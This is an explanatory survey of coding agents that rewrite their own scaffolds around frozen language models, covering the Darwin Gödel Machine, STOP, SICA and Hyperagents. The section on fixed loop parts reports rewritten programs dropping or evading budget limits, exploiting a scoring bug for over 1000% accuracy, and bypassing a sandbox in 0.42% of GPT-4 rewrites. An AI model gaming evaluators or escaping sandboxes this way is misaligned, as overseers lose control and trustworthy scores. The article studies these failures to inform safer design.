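# Self-improvement by rewriting scaffolding around a frozen AI model: how far it goes and what people still design

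## What changes and what stays fixed when a model's weights are frozen

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in steps. It reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and picks its next action. Its behaviour depends on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to text. It also depends on the software around the model, which researchers call the scaffold or the harness.

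Since about 2023, researchers have built agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, meaning their prompts, tools and code, while the model's weights stay fixed. Most of these systems use results on test tasks to decide which edits to keep. The approach is attractive partly for practical reasons. Training a large model takes a lot of computation, while a scaffold change is an edit to ordinary code that people can read, test and undo.

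### The model and its scaffold

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, write an agent as a pair:

A = (θ, Σ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the model's weights and Σ (sigma) for the scaffold. They split the scaffold into four components, Σ = (p, m, T, g):

- p is the prompts, the standing instructions that the model reads at the start of a task.
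- m is the memory, meaning stored notes from earlier work and the rules for retrieving and updating them.
- T is the set of tools the model can call, such as a command line, together with the format of each call.
- g is the remaining control logic: code that determines when to call the model, how many attempts to allow and which actions to block.

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text, and keeps nothing between calls. If it appears to remember something from an earlier call, that is because the scaffold put the information back into the input. The scaffold therefore controls both what goes into the model and which of its outputs turn into actions.

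Ren and colleagues also use X for the state of the current task, which includes the conversation so far, the current plan and other short-term working memory. The probability that the agent takes an action a is then π(a | X; θ, Σ). X can strongly affect the next step, but the agent normally discards it when the task ends. Lasting improvement with a frozen model therefore means changing (θ, Σ₀) to (θ, Σ₁), where Σ₁ is still in place when the next task arrives.

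### An agent gains a better file editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Its first version had two tools, a command line and a file editor that could only show or overwrite a whole file. To change one line of a thousand-line file with the editor, the model had to output all thousand lines again, and a slip in any of the other 999 could introduce a bug.

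A later version added editor commands that let the model view a chosen range of lines, replace one piece of text with another, insert text at a given line, or undo the last edit. To replace text, the model supplied the old text and the new text. The tool made the change only if the old text occurred exactly once in the file. Otherwise, it returned an error message and left the file unchanged.

The weights, θ, stay the same. The input now includes a description of the new commands, and the scaffold handles the output differently. Both are changes to T. With them, the same model produces a three-line edit where it used to produce a thousand-line file.

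The first version of the agent could already print or change single lines with ordinary shell commands, so the new editor only made careful edits easier. The editor's design may also matter a good deal. Zhang and colleagues compare two agents from the same run that both gained finer-grained editors, built differently. One solved 23.3% of its test tasks and the other 40.5%, but they descended from different parent versions, so the editors alone may not explain the gap.

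### Four kinds of change that people often merge

Reports of an AI system "improving" after release can mean different things. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) distinguishes extra computation at answer time, rewriting the scaffold, and training the model during use. A new training run is a fourth possibility.

| Change | Weights θ | Scaffold Σ | What remains afterwards |
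|---|---|---|---|
| More computation at answer time | same | same | an answer |
| Lasting scaffold rewrite | same | new | a changed agent |
| Training during use | new | same | new weights, if the system keeps them |
| New training run | new, perhaps with a new architecture | same or rebuilt | a new model |

More computation at answer time might mean letting the model reason for longer, or sampling twenty solutions and submitting the one that passes the most tests. This can raise a score considerably, but the next task still starts from the same agent.

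Training during use, also known as test-time training, is easy to confuse with this because both happen after release and use computation while someone waits for an answer. In test-time training, the system adjusts the model's weights using material close to the task, such as worked examples in the prompt or similar texts it retrieves. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that an evaluation that reports only total computation at answer time doesn't separate the two, so readers may attribute a gain to longer searching when it came from changed weights.

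One paper compares a frozen model to a craftsman whose hands stay the same while the workshop, which stands for the scaffold, changes. A sharper tool lets the same hands do more, but no change to the workshop makes them more dexterous. The paper also warns that a safety check that looks only for changed weights would detect training but miss a rewritten scaffold. How much a rewritten scaffold can add is still a hypothesis in the paper, which proposes an experiment to test it but does not run it.

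The categories can also combine. In its run on a set of programming exercises, the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote itself a loop that allows up to three attempts at a problem, runs the available tests after each one, and feeds the results into the next attempt. The loop is a lasting change to g, but the attempts are answer-time computation that the agent must repeat on every task. Running the old agent three times might have achieved some of the gain from such a rewrite without any self-modification. Testing this requires a comparison in which both agents have the same compute budget. Zhang and colleagues report that their higher-scoring agents cost more to run than the first one, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

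### Why a better answer is not a better agent

A common technique has a model write a draft, criticise it and revise it. This often improves the result, but not reliably. A second survey, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), cites studies in which models that corrected themselves without outside evidence made their answers worse. Even when revision works, Liu and colleagues do not count it as lasting improvement. They judge that by which object the revision changes, regardless of whether the criticism came from the model or from an external tool such as a code interpreter. Saving the revised answer is not enough to meet their test.

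Suppose an agent fixes a bug in Django, a widely used web framework, after four rounds of revision. The fix improves Django, but only X has changed, and the agent no longer has X when it starts on a bug in another project. It still has the same θ and Σ, so it will need four rounds again.

In an example from Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, an agent is stuck on a flaky test, one that sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the code under repair. It writes a short script that isolates the test, which lets it check fixes that it could not check before. If the scaffold keeps the script for later work, T has grown and the agent has changed. If the same script is deleted with the task's temporary files, it was just another part of X.

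### Two benchmarks and what their scores mean

Most of the evidence on self-rewriting agents comes from coding benchmarks, and two recur throughout the literature.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that human reviewers selected from a larger set. Each task comes from a real issue report in an open-source Python project. The agent receives the report and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code. The scorer runs tests that the agent has not seen. A task counts as solved only if all the required tests pass, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

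Running all 500 tasks is expensive, so researchers often use fewer. Zhang and colleagues evaluated their most promising agents on 200 tasks and the rest on 60 or fewer. One task changes the score by half a percentage point on the larger set and by about 1.7 points on a set of 60, so small differences between agents are weak evidence that one is better.

SWE-bench Verified has also become less reliable. OpenAI published it in August 2024, but the company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that tasks and solutions had leaked into training data, and recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about one in six of all the benchmark's problems, had faulty tests that rejected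 correct solutions. The leak distorts a before-and-after comparison less when both runs use the same frozen model, because whatever θ memorised in training is present both times. But a new scaffold could still make the memorised solutions easier to retrieve.

Polyglot tests a wider range of languages on smaller problems. Aider (2024), an open-source coding assistant project, assembled it from 225 exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, taken from Exercism, a site for people learning to program. The project kept only exercises that three or fewer of the models it tried had solved. Most of the work in each exercise is writing a solution in a single file, whereas a SWE-bench task may require edits across several.

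The score is again the percentage solved, but the rules vary. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* explains that under the standard procedure, a model that fails the first time sees the test results and gets a second attempt. Zhang and colleagues allowed one attempt and never showed their agents the official results, so their figures look low beside the public leaderboard. They also used older models. The best score at the benchmark's launch was 62%, and the score tracker *Aider-Polyglot*, from LLM Stats, lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at 88.0%.

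In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) measured their system mainly on SWE-bench Pro and used SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot to check whether the gains carried over to other tasks.

A score on any of these benchmarks depends on both the model's weights θ and its scaffold Σ. Improving either one can raise the score, so researchers need to hold θ fixed to attribute a gain to the scaffold.

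### From proof to testing

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is much older than language models. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s about machines that could design better machines. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO modified its own problem-solving rules, but it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove bad rules.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design that needs no such user. The machine starts with one program that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. It also holds axioms describing its hardware, its own code, what is known of its environment, and its utility function, which is typically its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites and, for each one, tries to prove that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code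 as it is. When a proof succeeds, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The proof must show that making the rewrite now is better than leaving the code alone. This is a strict test because an unchanged machine would keep searching and might find something better later. Schmidhuber concludes that each accepted rewrite is the best available, relative to the machine's axioms and resources. However, the machine must pass up every improvement whose value it cannot prove, either because the axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long.

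Requiring proof that a change will help rules out nearly every change to agents built on language models. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Whether this seemingly helpful tool improves the agent depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody knows how to prove in advance that such a change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore makes the change, runs the new version on benchmark tasks and checks the score.

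A test result is much weaker evidence than a proof. It covers a few dozen or a few hundred tasks, it is noisy, and it does not directly measure how well the new version will carry out the next rewrite, which Schmidhuber's proof had to take into account. Zhang and colleagues address this by assuming that rewriting one's own code is itself a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself.

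Researchers disagree about how far a system can improve by rewriting its scaffold Σ while the model's weights θ stay fixed, and about whether a rising score would show that the system is getting better at improving itself. Some expect the gains to continue, because better agents should write better rewrites. Others expect the frozen model to set a limit that no scaffold can overcome. Still others question what the scores measure, since an agent can solve more tasks because people designed a good search around it, or because it uses more resources on each task, without getting better at producing the next improvement.

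## How a self-rewriting loop runs and which parts people design

A self-rewriting system consists of agents and a program that runs them. The task agent solves the tasks that count towards the score. The improver proposes and writes changes to the agent's code. The program, or outer loop, picks the version to modify, scores the result and determines what to keep.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), one coding agent serves as both task agent and improver, but it cannot edit the outer loop. Liu and colleagues use "improver" more broadly to mean whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. By that definition, DGM can rewrite only the part of its improver that applies changes, because people wrote the procedures for proposing, evaluating and selecting them.

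### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

A DGM run starts with one agent in an archive, which stores the versions that new agents can branch from. Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent.

The outer loop first picks a parent from the archive at random, with some agents more likely to be picked than others. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then analyzes a task that the parent failed. It receives the parent's source code, the log of the attempt, the original issue report, the attempted fix, and the hidden tests and their results.

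Zhang and colleagues wrote the prompt that has o1 use this material to summarize the attempt, list possible improvements and plan one of them in detail. The plan has to help with coding in general, so it can't be for a tool that works for only one project. o1 then writes the plan as an issue report, the same format as a SWE-bench task.

The parent acts on this report as it would any other coding job, except that it changes its own code. The modified version is the child, and the parent stays in the archive unchanged.

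Because o1 sees the hidden tests, its proposals could introduce answers to particular tasks into the child's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this. They also note that the changes often helped on other tasks and with other models, which would be unlikely if the code relied on memorised answers.

Next, the outer loop tests the child in stages, starting with ten SWE-bench tasks, all from Django, to check that it can still edit a codebase. A child that passes gets 50 more, which Zhang and colleagues based on a smaller set meant to represent the whole benchmark. If it solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best agents in the archive, it gets another 140, for a total of 200. Polyglot has only two stages, and a child must solve more than 40% of the first ten tasks to reach the other 50.

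The staging saves money. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and testing one of them on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. A full run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks.

Finally, the outer loop adds the child to the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase. About half of the children in the SWE-bench run met this condition, and the loop discarded the rest. A child does not have to score higher than its parent. Twice in the best SWE-bench agent's lineage, a child scored lower than its parent, and a rule requiring improvement would have ended that lineage.

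### How the loop picks a parent

The draw favours agents that score well and have few children. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, describe a successor to DGM that uses a slightly revised version of the rule. For each agent i in the archive, with score α_i and n_i working children, the outer loop computes:

- s_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(α_i − α_mid))), where λ = 10 and α_mid is the mean score of the three best agents
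- h_i = 1 / (1 + n_i)
- p_i = s_i h_i / Σ_j s_j h_j, the chance that agent i becomes the parent

The first line is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the midpoint α_mid. The constant λ sets its steepness. With λ = 10, an agent 0.1 above the midpoint gets 0.73 and an agent 0.1 below it gets 0.27. The second line cuts an agent's weight to half its original value after its first child and to a third after its second. The last line turns the weights into probabilities.

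Suppose the archive holds four agents. The three best scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, so the midpoint is about 0.433.

| Agent | Score | Children | s | h | s × h | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 0.661 | 0.20 | 0.132 | 16% |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.417 | 1.00 | 0.417 | 49% |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 0.417 | 0.50 | 0.209 | 25% |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 0.088 | 1.00 | 0.088 | 10% |

A has the best score but only the third-best chance of becoming the parent, because it already has four children. If none of the agents had children, A's chance would be 42%. Even D, which solves less than half as many tasks as A, becomes the parent about one time in ten.

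DGM itself used a fixed midpoint of 0.5 and left out agents with a perfect score. For these four agents, that version gives almost the same chances (18%, 49%, 24% and 9%). The two versions differ more as the agents in the archive improve. With the midpoint at 0.5, agents that score 0.8 and 0.9 get nearly equal s values of 0.95 and 0.98. If the three best agents average 0.9, the moving midpoint gives the same two agents s values of 0.27 and 0.50.

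Both versions count only children that work, so a parent whose children all break keeps its full weight, and the loop can keep using iterations on it.

### Four other designs

Four related systems differ from DGM, and from one another, in what the agent may edit and in what happens to the result.

The oldest of the four is the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP). Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, start with a short program, the seed improver, whose job is to improve other programs. It takes a scoring function u, a starting solution s and a language model L, asks the model for several candidate solutions and returns the one that scores best:

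s′ = I(u, s, L)

The improver I is a program too, so it can also work on its own code. For this it needs a score for improvers. Zelikman and colleagues use the average result that an improver achieves on a set D of ordinary tasks:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

Each round then replaces the improver with its own output:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

STOP has no archive, so each round starts from the latest improver, and a bad rewrite can lead to worse ones. But the editable part includes the search method. GPT-4 wrote some improvers that kept several of the best attempts and extended each, and others that combined solutions as in biological evolution. In DGM, comparable choices are part of the fixed outer loop.

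*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) separates the improver from the task agent. The improver, called the meta agent, writes new task agents but never changes itself. For each new agent, it writes a single function called "forward", which takes a task and returns an answer. Hu and colleagues wrote the rest, a framework of fewer than 100 lines with basic functions such as calling the model and formatting prompts.

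In each iteration, the meta agent reads the archive, describes a new design, turns it into code and reviews it twice to make sure it is novel. The outer loop scores the design on validation tasks, which are separate from the final test. If the code fails, the meta agent can try to repair it up to five times. The design then joins the archive with its score. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes one more step in this kind of loop, in which a function selects the part of the archive that the meta agent sees.

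For a run on visual logic puzzles, Hu and colleagues started the archive with five human-designed methods. They used GPT-4 as the meta agent and the cheaper GPT-3.5 inside the task agents, and stopped after 25 iterations.

Gödel Agent makes the improver editable. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, describe systems like ADAS with the formula π_{t+1} = I(π_t, r_t). A fixed learning procedure I takes the current policy π, meaning the method for solving tasks, together with its score r, and returns a new policy. In Gödel Agent the procedure also returns a new version of itself:

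π_{t+1}, I_{t+1} = I_t(π_t, I_t, r_t, g)

Here g is a goal that people state in advance, such as solving maths problems as accurately as possible. The agent starts with four actions: reading its own code, testing its current policy, rewriting its code and beginning another round. It rewrites its code while running by replacing functions in working memory, which programmers call monkey patching. At the end of each round, the main function calls itself, and the new call runs the new code.

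People still supply the goal, the scoring function, the first policy and the first learning procedure, although Yin and colleagues present the self-rewriting loop as removing human design from the agent. They also added error recovery and extra tools to make up for weaknesses in the models of the time. For a fair comparison with other methods, they ran a version limited to GPT-3.5 and barred from outside sources. Their other version had neither limit, so its results cannot show what rewriting alone achieved with a given model.

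The system most similar to DGM is SICA, which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) built at about the same time and describe in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. Like DGM, it has a coding agent edit its own codebase and keeps an archive. But in SICA, the best agent so far always makes the next edit. If the four agents in the example above had equal costs, SICA would pick A every time.

"Best" here depends on a formula with weights that Robeyns and colleagues set by hand:

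U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

The outer loop cancels any attempt after 300 seconds and halves U for that attempt. Costs above $10 count as $10.

With these scoring weights, an agent that gave up on every task at once, spending nothing, would get 0.5, about the same as an agent that solved every task but used almost five minutes and ten dollars on each. Cutting the average time by one minute is worth as much as solving an extra ten percent of the tasks. Robeyns and colleagues report that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower costs, and that the short time limit probably lowered the first agent's results below what its model could normally achieve.

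### What each system can edit

The table compares the four designs with DGM and Hyperagents.

| System | Editable | Fixed | Starting point for the next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP (2023) | the improver, including its prompt and search method | scoring functions, tasks, model, number of rounds | the latest improver |
| ADAS (2024) | one function in the task agent | meta agent, framework, validation tasks, scoring, number of iterations | the archive, which the meta agent reads before writing a new design |
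| Gödel Agent (2024) | the policy and the learning procedure | goal, scoring function, task environment | the running program |
| SICA (2025) | the agent's whole codebase, including tools, sub-agents and oversight | formula for U, time and cost limits, rule for choosing the next editor | the agent with the highest U |
| DGM (2025) | the agent's codebase, including tools, prompts and workflow | diagnosis step, tests, thresholds, archive rules, parent selection | a parent from a weighted draw |
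| Hyperagents (2026) | task agent and meta agent | evaluator, task data, model, iteration budget, parent selection | a parent from a weighted draw |

The boundary between what people design and what the agent rewrites is sometimes blurry. In SICA, two of the benchmarks sit inside the codebase that the agent edits, so the agent could in principle make them easier. One asks the agent to reproduce a past change to a file, and the other asks it to find where a program defines a given name.

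Hyperagents grew out of a weakness in DGM. A DGM agent can't change the diagnosis step, which uses o1 and a fixed prompt, so the same prompt determines what kind of improvement the agent attempts, however good it becomes at coding. The prompt also assumes that the tasks involve coding. When Zhang and colleagues tried DGM on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, it made no progress until they rewrote the prompt by hand.

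A hyperagent combines a task agent and a meta agent in one program, and the meta agent can edit all of it, including itself. The meta agent's first prompt is a single line, "Modify any part of the codebase", followed by the location of the code. The meta agent also receives the location of earlier evaluation results and the number of iterations left. It has to decide what to look at and what to change.

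In *Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues, the agent can change its prompts, tools, memory, logging and error handling, how it extracts answers from the model's output, and the number and order of calls to the model. Each iteration must finish within a time limit. The agent cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the model, the total number of iterations or, in the main experiments, the parent-selection rule.

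### Choices that are easy to miss

People also make many smaller decisions before a run starts, and some affect the results as much as the choice of what to make editable.

People design the seed agent. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the first DGM agent simple so that any improvement would show clearly. Robeyns and colleagues started SICA with several sub-agents and an automatic overseer. The first hyperagent already had the finer editing commands that a DGM agent had to write for itself, but it had no code for putting its answers into the required format, so it scored zero on the paper-acceptance task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of its early improvement on that task was learning the format.

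The diagnosis prompt in DGM contains a lot of engineering advice. It describes how the agent's code is organised and includes a warning against loops that might never end. According to the prompt, the agent is good at picking the right tool, so a proposal should not force it to use a particular one. The prompt also includes a request for tools that work in any project, so a run that finds a general-purpose tool has followed an instruction to look for one. The advice is sensible, but it comes from people who had already thought about what makes a good coding agent.

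Designers can choose different models for different jobs in the system. DGM used o1 to diagnose failures and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit the code. Claude also solved the tasks on SWE-bench, but o3-mini solved them on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues assume that coding and self-rewriting improve together, but in the Polyglot run they depended on different models. A higher Polyglot score showed that the scaffold worked better with o3-mini, but it was weaker evidence of how well the same scaffold would guide Claude through the next rewrite.

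For DGM, Zhang and colleagues chose the 40% threshold on SWE-bench as a rule of thumb, after seeing how noisy the scores were in early runs. The Polyglot threshold can be harsh because it depends on only ten tasks. In *Hyperagents*, an agent that solves exactly four of them is not tested on the other 50, and the outer loop counts those as failures, so its score is 4 out of 60, or about 7%. If all tasks were equally hard, an agent that solves 40% of them on average would miss the threshold on the first ten about 63% of the time. An agent that misses it stays in the archive if it works, but is much less likely to become a parent.

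Somebody also has to choose a rule for picking the final agent at the end of a run. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues take the agent with the best validation score and run it on held-out tasks, which were not used to choose between versions. Where there is no validation set, as on Polyglot, they use the training score. When dozens of agents have noisy scores, the top scorer probably owes part of its score to luck. The winner of DGM's Polyglot run solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used to select it but 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the seed agent solved about 14% of both. Testing the final agent on new tasks corrects for this luck, which can inflate a best-so-far curve from the search.

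### Why researchers keep parts of the loop fixed

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for their boundary: safety, preventing agents from gaming the evaluation, and keeping runs comparable.

The simplest reason to keep parts of the loop fixed is that an agent able to give itself more iterations or easier tasks would get a score that isn't comparable with one from another run. Zhang and colleagues also kept parent selection fixed to isolate the effect of an editable meta agent. If both had changed at once, they could not have told which one produced the gains.

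STOP shows why gaming is a practical concern. Zelikman and colleagues first wrote the limits on the improver's budget into the seed improver's prompt, where the improver could edit them. Later versions often left the limits out, supposedly to simplify the code. Programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the loop selected them. Zelikman and colleagues then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, outside the code that the improver rewrites, and enforced them through the object that gives the improver access to the model. At least one proposed improver tried to create a new object with a larger budget.

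Preventing an agent from editing its evaluator does not stop it from exploiting mistakes in the evaluator. The scoring code for one STOP task compared a list of predictions with the correct answers but did not check the shape of the list. A rewritten program returned its predictions in a different shape and received an accuracy score of more than 1000%. Zhang and colleagues say that hiding the test tasks in Hyperagents prevents the answers from leaking, but that agents can still game the training score.

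The systems all use sandboxes, closed environments that keep a program away from the rest of the computer, but they still differ on safety. To test whether a model would bypass a sandbox, Zelikman and colleagues gave the seed improver a setting that turned the sandbox on and had GPT-4 write 10,000 improvements. The new code bypassed the sandbox in 0.42% of them, usually with a comment about efficiency, and an explicit warning did not lower the rate. GPT-4 is an old model, but the experiment shows why a safety setting should not be in code that the agent can rewrite.

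SICA's overseer is a language model that checks on the running agent about every 30 seconds and can send it a message or cancel its work. Robeyns and colleagues count the overseer among their main safety measures, but they also list oversight among the parts that the agent may improve. For DGM, Zhang and colleagues instead suggest exploring a design in which an unmodifiable part of the system evaluates the rest and can stop it.

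Other parts are fixed for practical reasons. Hu and colleagues say the ADAS meta agent could in theory program everything from scratch, but this would be inefficient. Zhang and colleagues used o1 for the diagnosis step in DGM because it reasoned better than the other models available to them at the time. They see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent diagnose itself, and they leave making the outer loop editable to future work.

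Researchers have kept improving the fixed parts by hand. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that DGM and similar systems waste most of the archive, because each edit draws on a single attempt at a single task. Their system adds two kinds of edit. In one, the agent compares its attempts at two different tasks to find a weakness that shows up in both. In the other, it compares its own attempt with that of an agent from another branch of the archive. People set how often each kind occurs and how strongly the loop favours tasks that some agent has already failed. The agents get better evidence, but the outer loop contains more human design than before.

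A loop can also be allowed to change parts that people would otherwise design. Zhang and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which hyperagents edit the parent-selection rule. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes RQGM, a system that can change its evaluator between phases of a run but not during a phase. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues accept that every working system has something it cannot change, such as its hardware or its objective, and propose to keep expanding what it can change.

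## The case that rewriting the scaffold can keep producing gains

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) raised its score on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 iterations without changing the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues think that systems like it could go much further, for three reasons. The scaffold is written in a general-purpose language, so it can become any program. DGM's archive keeps weak agents that may later lead to strong ones. And an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing its own code, so each gain should help produce the next.

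The last of these reasons depends on the task being coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues try to remove that restriction.

### A scaffold can be any program

Earlier methods for automatically designing AI systems searched among options people had set out in advance. DGM's agents write Python instead. Python is Turing-complete, so given enough time and memory, a Python program can carry out any computation a computer can. An agent could therefore build a database of its past mistakes, a program that checks proofs, or a team of agents that review one another's work.

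It could even write a script to train a new model. Zhang and colleagues include this in their long-term vision but did not try it, partly because of the computation it would take. Training a new model would also mean that the model was no longer frozen.

Zhang and colleagues expect scaffolds to keep mattering as models improve. Better models have already allowed simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, but the researchers argue that a model cannot absorb some components, such as external memory, advanced tools and parallel attempts, and that harder real-world tasks will need them. Memory is probably the clearest case, since something outside the model has to store what it worked out last week.

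### Why the archive keeps weak agents

A search that always continues from the best version so far can reach a version that no single edit improves, even though a much better one is several edits away. DGM can go back and branch from another agent in its archive. Zhang and colleagues compare the archive to science, where a finding may turn out to be useful long after its discovery. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, built on decades of work on other neural networks.

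Scores dipped twice in the best SWE-bench agent's lineage, at iterations 4 and 56, but further changes along the same path led to an agent that beat all of its predecessors. Zhang and colleagues report in *Hyperagents* that many of their winning lineages also passed through weaker agents.

A dip in the score does not prove that the agent became worse. If an agent has a 40% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, its score will typically vary by about six percentage points from one test to the next. The archive can preserve a change that has not helped yet, or stop an unlucky test from ending a good lineage, but only the first use supports the comparison with science. Retesting the agents at both dips and their parents on more tasks would help show whether the agents had become worse or the tests were unlucky.

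Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of DGM that chose parents differently. The first agent scored 20.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on the Polyglot tasks used in the search.

| Version | Next parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | weighted draw from the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

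The version without an archive is a weak baseline because a single bad edit can hold back the rest of the run. It also cost less than half as much to run as DGM. The greedy version is a better test of whether weak agents are worth keeping, and DGM beats it by about ten points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot. Three runs of DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there probably isn't just the result of a lucky run. But Zhang and colleagues report only one score per benchmark for the greedy version.

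Later systems have kept the archive and changed how the search uses it. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes one called Group-Evolving Agents, which combines agents from different branches. *DarwinX* (2026) presents a system whose archive is a tree, with branches that stay available long after they were last extended. But DarwinX keeps an edit only if it lets the agent solve something new without breaking what the agent could already do. The agents at DGM's two dips would probably have failed that test.

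### Is a better coder a better self-improver?

The case for compounding gains rests on what Zhang and colleagues call a key assumption, that agents that are better at coding are also better at modifying themselves. This is plausible for some changes. An editor that can replace a few lines of a file helps an agent fix a bug in Django, and it helps just as much when the file is part of the agent's own code. If the assumption holds, the benchmark measures both abilities, and a loop that favours agents that solve more tasks also favours agents that are better at improving themselves.

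Sakana AI, where some of the researchers worked, goes further in its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. It claims the results show that an agent that does better on coding challenges has also become better at improving itself. The rise from 20.0% to 50.0% does not show this, because those scores measure only the share of bugs the agent fixed.

Even in coding, a SWE-bench task differs from self-improvement because it starts with a report of what is wrong, while an agent improving itself first has to work out what to change. In DGM, o1 does that part, and the agent's benchmark score is weak evidence of whether the agent could do it.

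The Huxley-Gödel Machine is a later system whose designers also identified a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). The system rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, so an agent with a modest score can rank highly.

Outside coding, the assumption is much weaker. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes poetry. Becoming a better poet would not necessarily make it better at modifying its own code.

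Suppose one agent writes good poems but often breaks files when it edits them, and another writes mediocre poems but edits reliably. A loop that scores poems will pick the first agent more often. Its children will inherit the poor editing, and many of them may not work at all. The poems might improve for a while, but the loop doesn't directly select for agents that are good at making changes.

### Putting the improver inside the program

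Adding a second improver to improve the first would still leave a fixed part. People would have to design the second improver, and its design would limit what the first could become. A third improver could improve the second, but the third would then be fixed, and so on. Zhang and colleagues call this an infinite regress.

A hyperagent avoids the stack by putting the task agent and the improver in one program that the improver can edit. In the poetry example, the improver could rewrite the instructions for composing poems and, in the same edit, add a test that catches broken files before they reach the next generation. The test would improve the improver even though it has nothing to do with poetry.

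Zhang and colleagues tested this on two tasks outside coding. One was the paper-acceptance task. In the other, the agent wrote reward functions, which are formulas that score behaviour during training, for a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the goal was to make the robot walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new formula for raising the robot's body as high as possible, for which jumping works better than standing tall.

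The original DGM had a median score of zero on both final tests. A version customised with a hand-written diagnosis prompt for each task reached 59.0% accuracy on the papers and 0.348 on the robot task. Hyperagents reached 71.0% and 0.372 without such prompts. These scores are medians of five runs, and the differences between hyperagents and the customised DGM were not statistically significant.

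The results support the claim that people do not need to redesign the improvement procedure for every new task. They are weaker evidence about the alignment assumption itself, because a better hand-written prompt recovered most of the score even though the improver could not edit it. On Polyglot, where the original assumption is most plausible, hyperagents did about as well as DGM. Their best agents solved a median of 26.7% of the full benchmark, compared with 30.7% for DGM's best agent, but hyperagents started from a lower score.

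The outer loop still scores only task performance, so a better improver doesn't raise the score until its descendants do better, and by then other changes may have contributed. Hyperagents can improve the improver even if it needs different skills from the task agent, but they are not guaranteed to. Checking whether they do requires a separate test of the improver.

### What the systems built

The best SWE-bench agent resulted from six code changes, which Zhang and colleagues publish in full:

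1. A check that rejects a fix if it is empty or changes only test files, and allows up to three attempts.
2. A way to view chosen lines of a file.
3. A command that replaces one piece of text.
4. A summary of older messages when the conversation becomes too long for the model.
5. Up to three candidate fixes, with tests run on each and a reviewing model to choose between them.
6. A history of earlier attempts and their test results, which the model sees before it tries again. The reviewer now steps in only to break ties.

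Many of the run's later innovations built on the text-replacement command. The last two changes also built on the first by extending its loop of repeated attempts. Zhang and colleagues hoped to see this kind of accumulation.

The published code also shows that people had supplied some of the parts the agent used. Before the first of the six changes, the codebase already contained instructions for running tests and a function for breaking ties between candidate fixes. The fifth change improved the design by connecting them to the new loop.

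The hyperagents also built tools for the improver. One tracked the score of each generation and compared the average of the latest five scores with the average of the previous five to judge whether progress was continuing. Another checked for lopsided predictions. In one case, the agent was accepting 99% of papers and getting only 49% of its decisions right. After the improver found and corrected the bias, accuracy rose to 63%.

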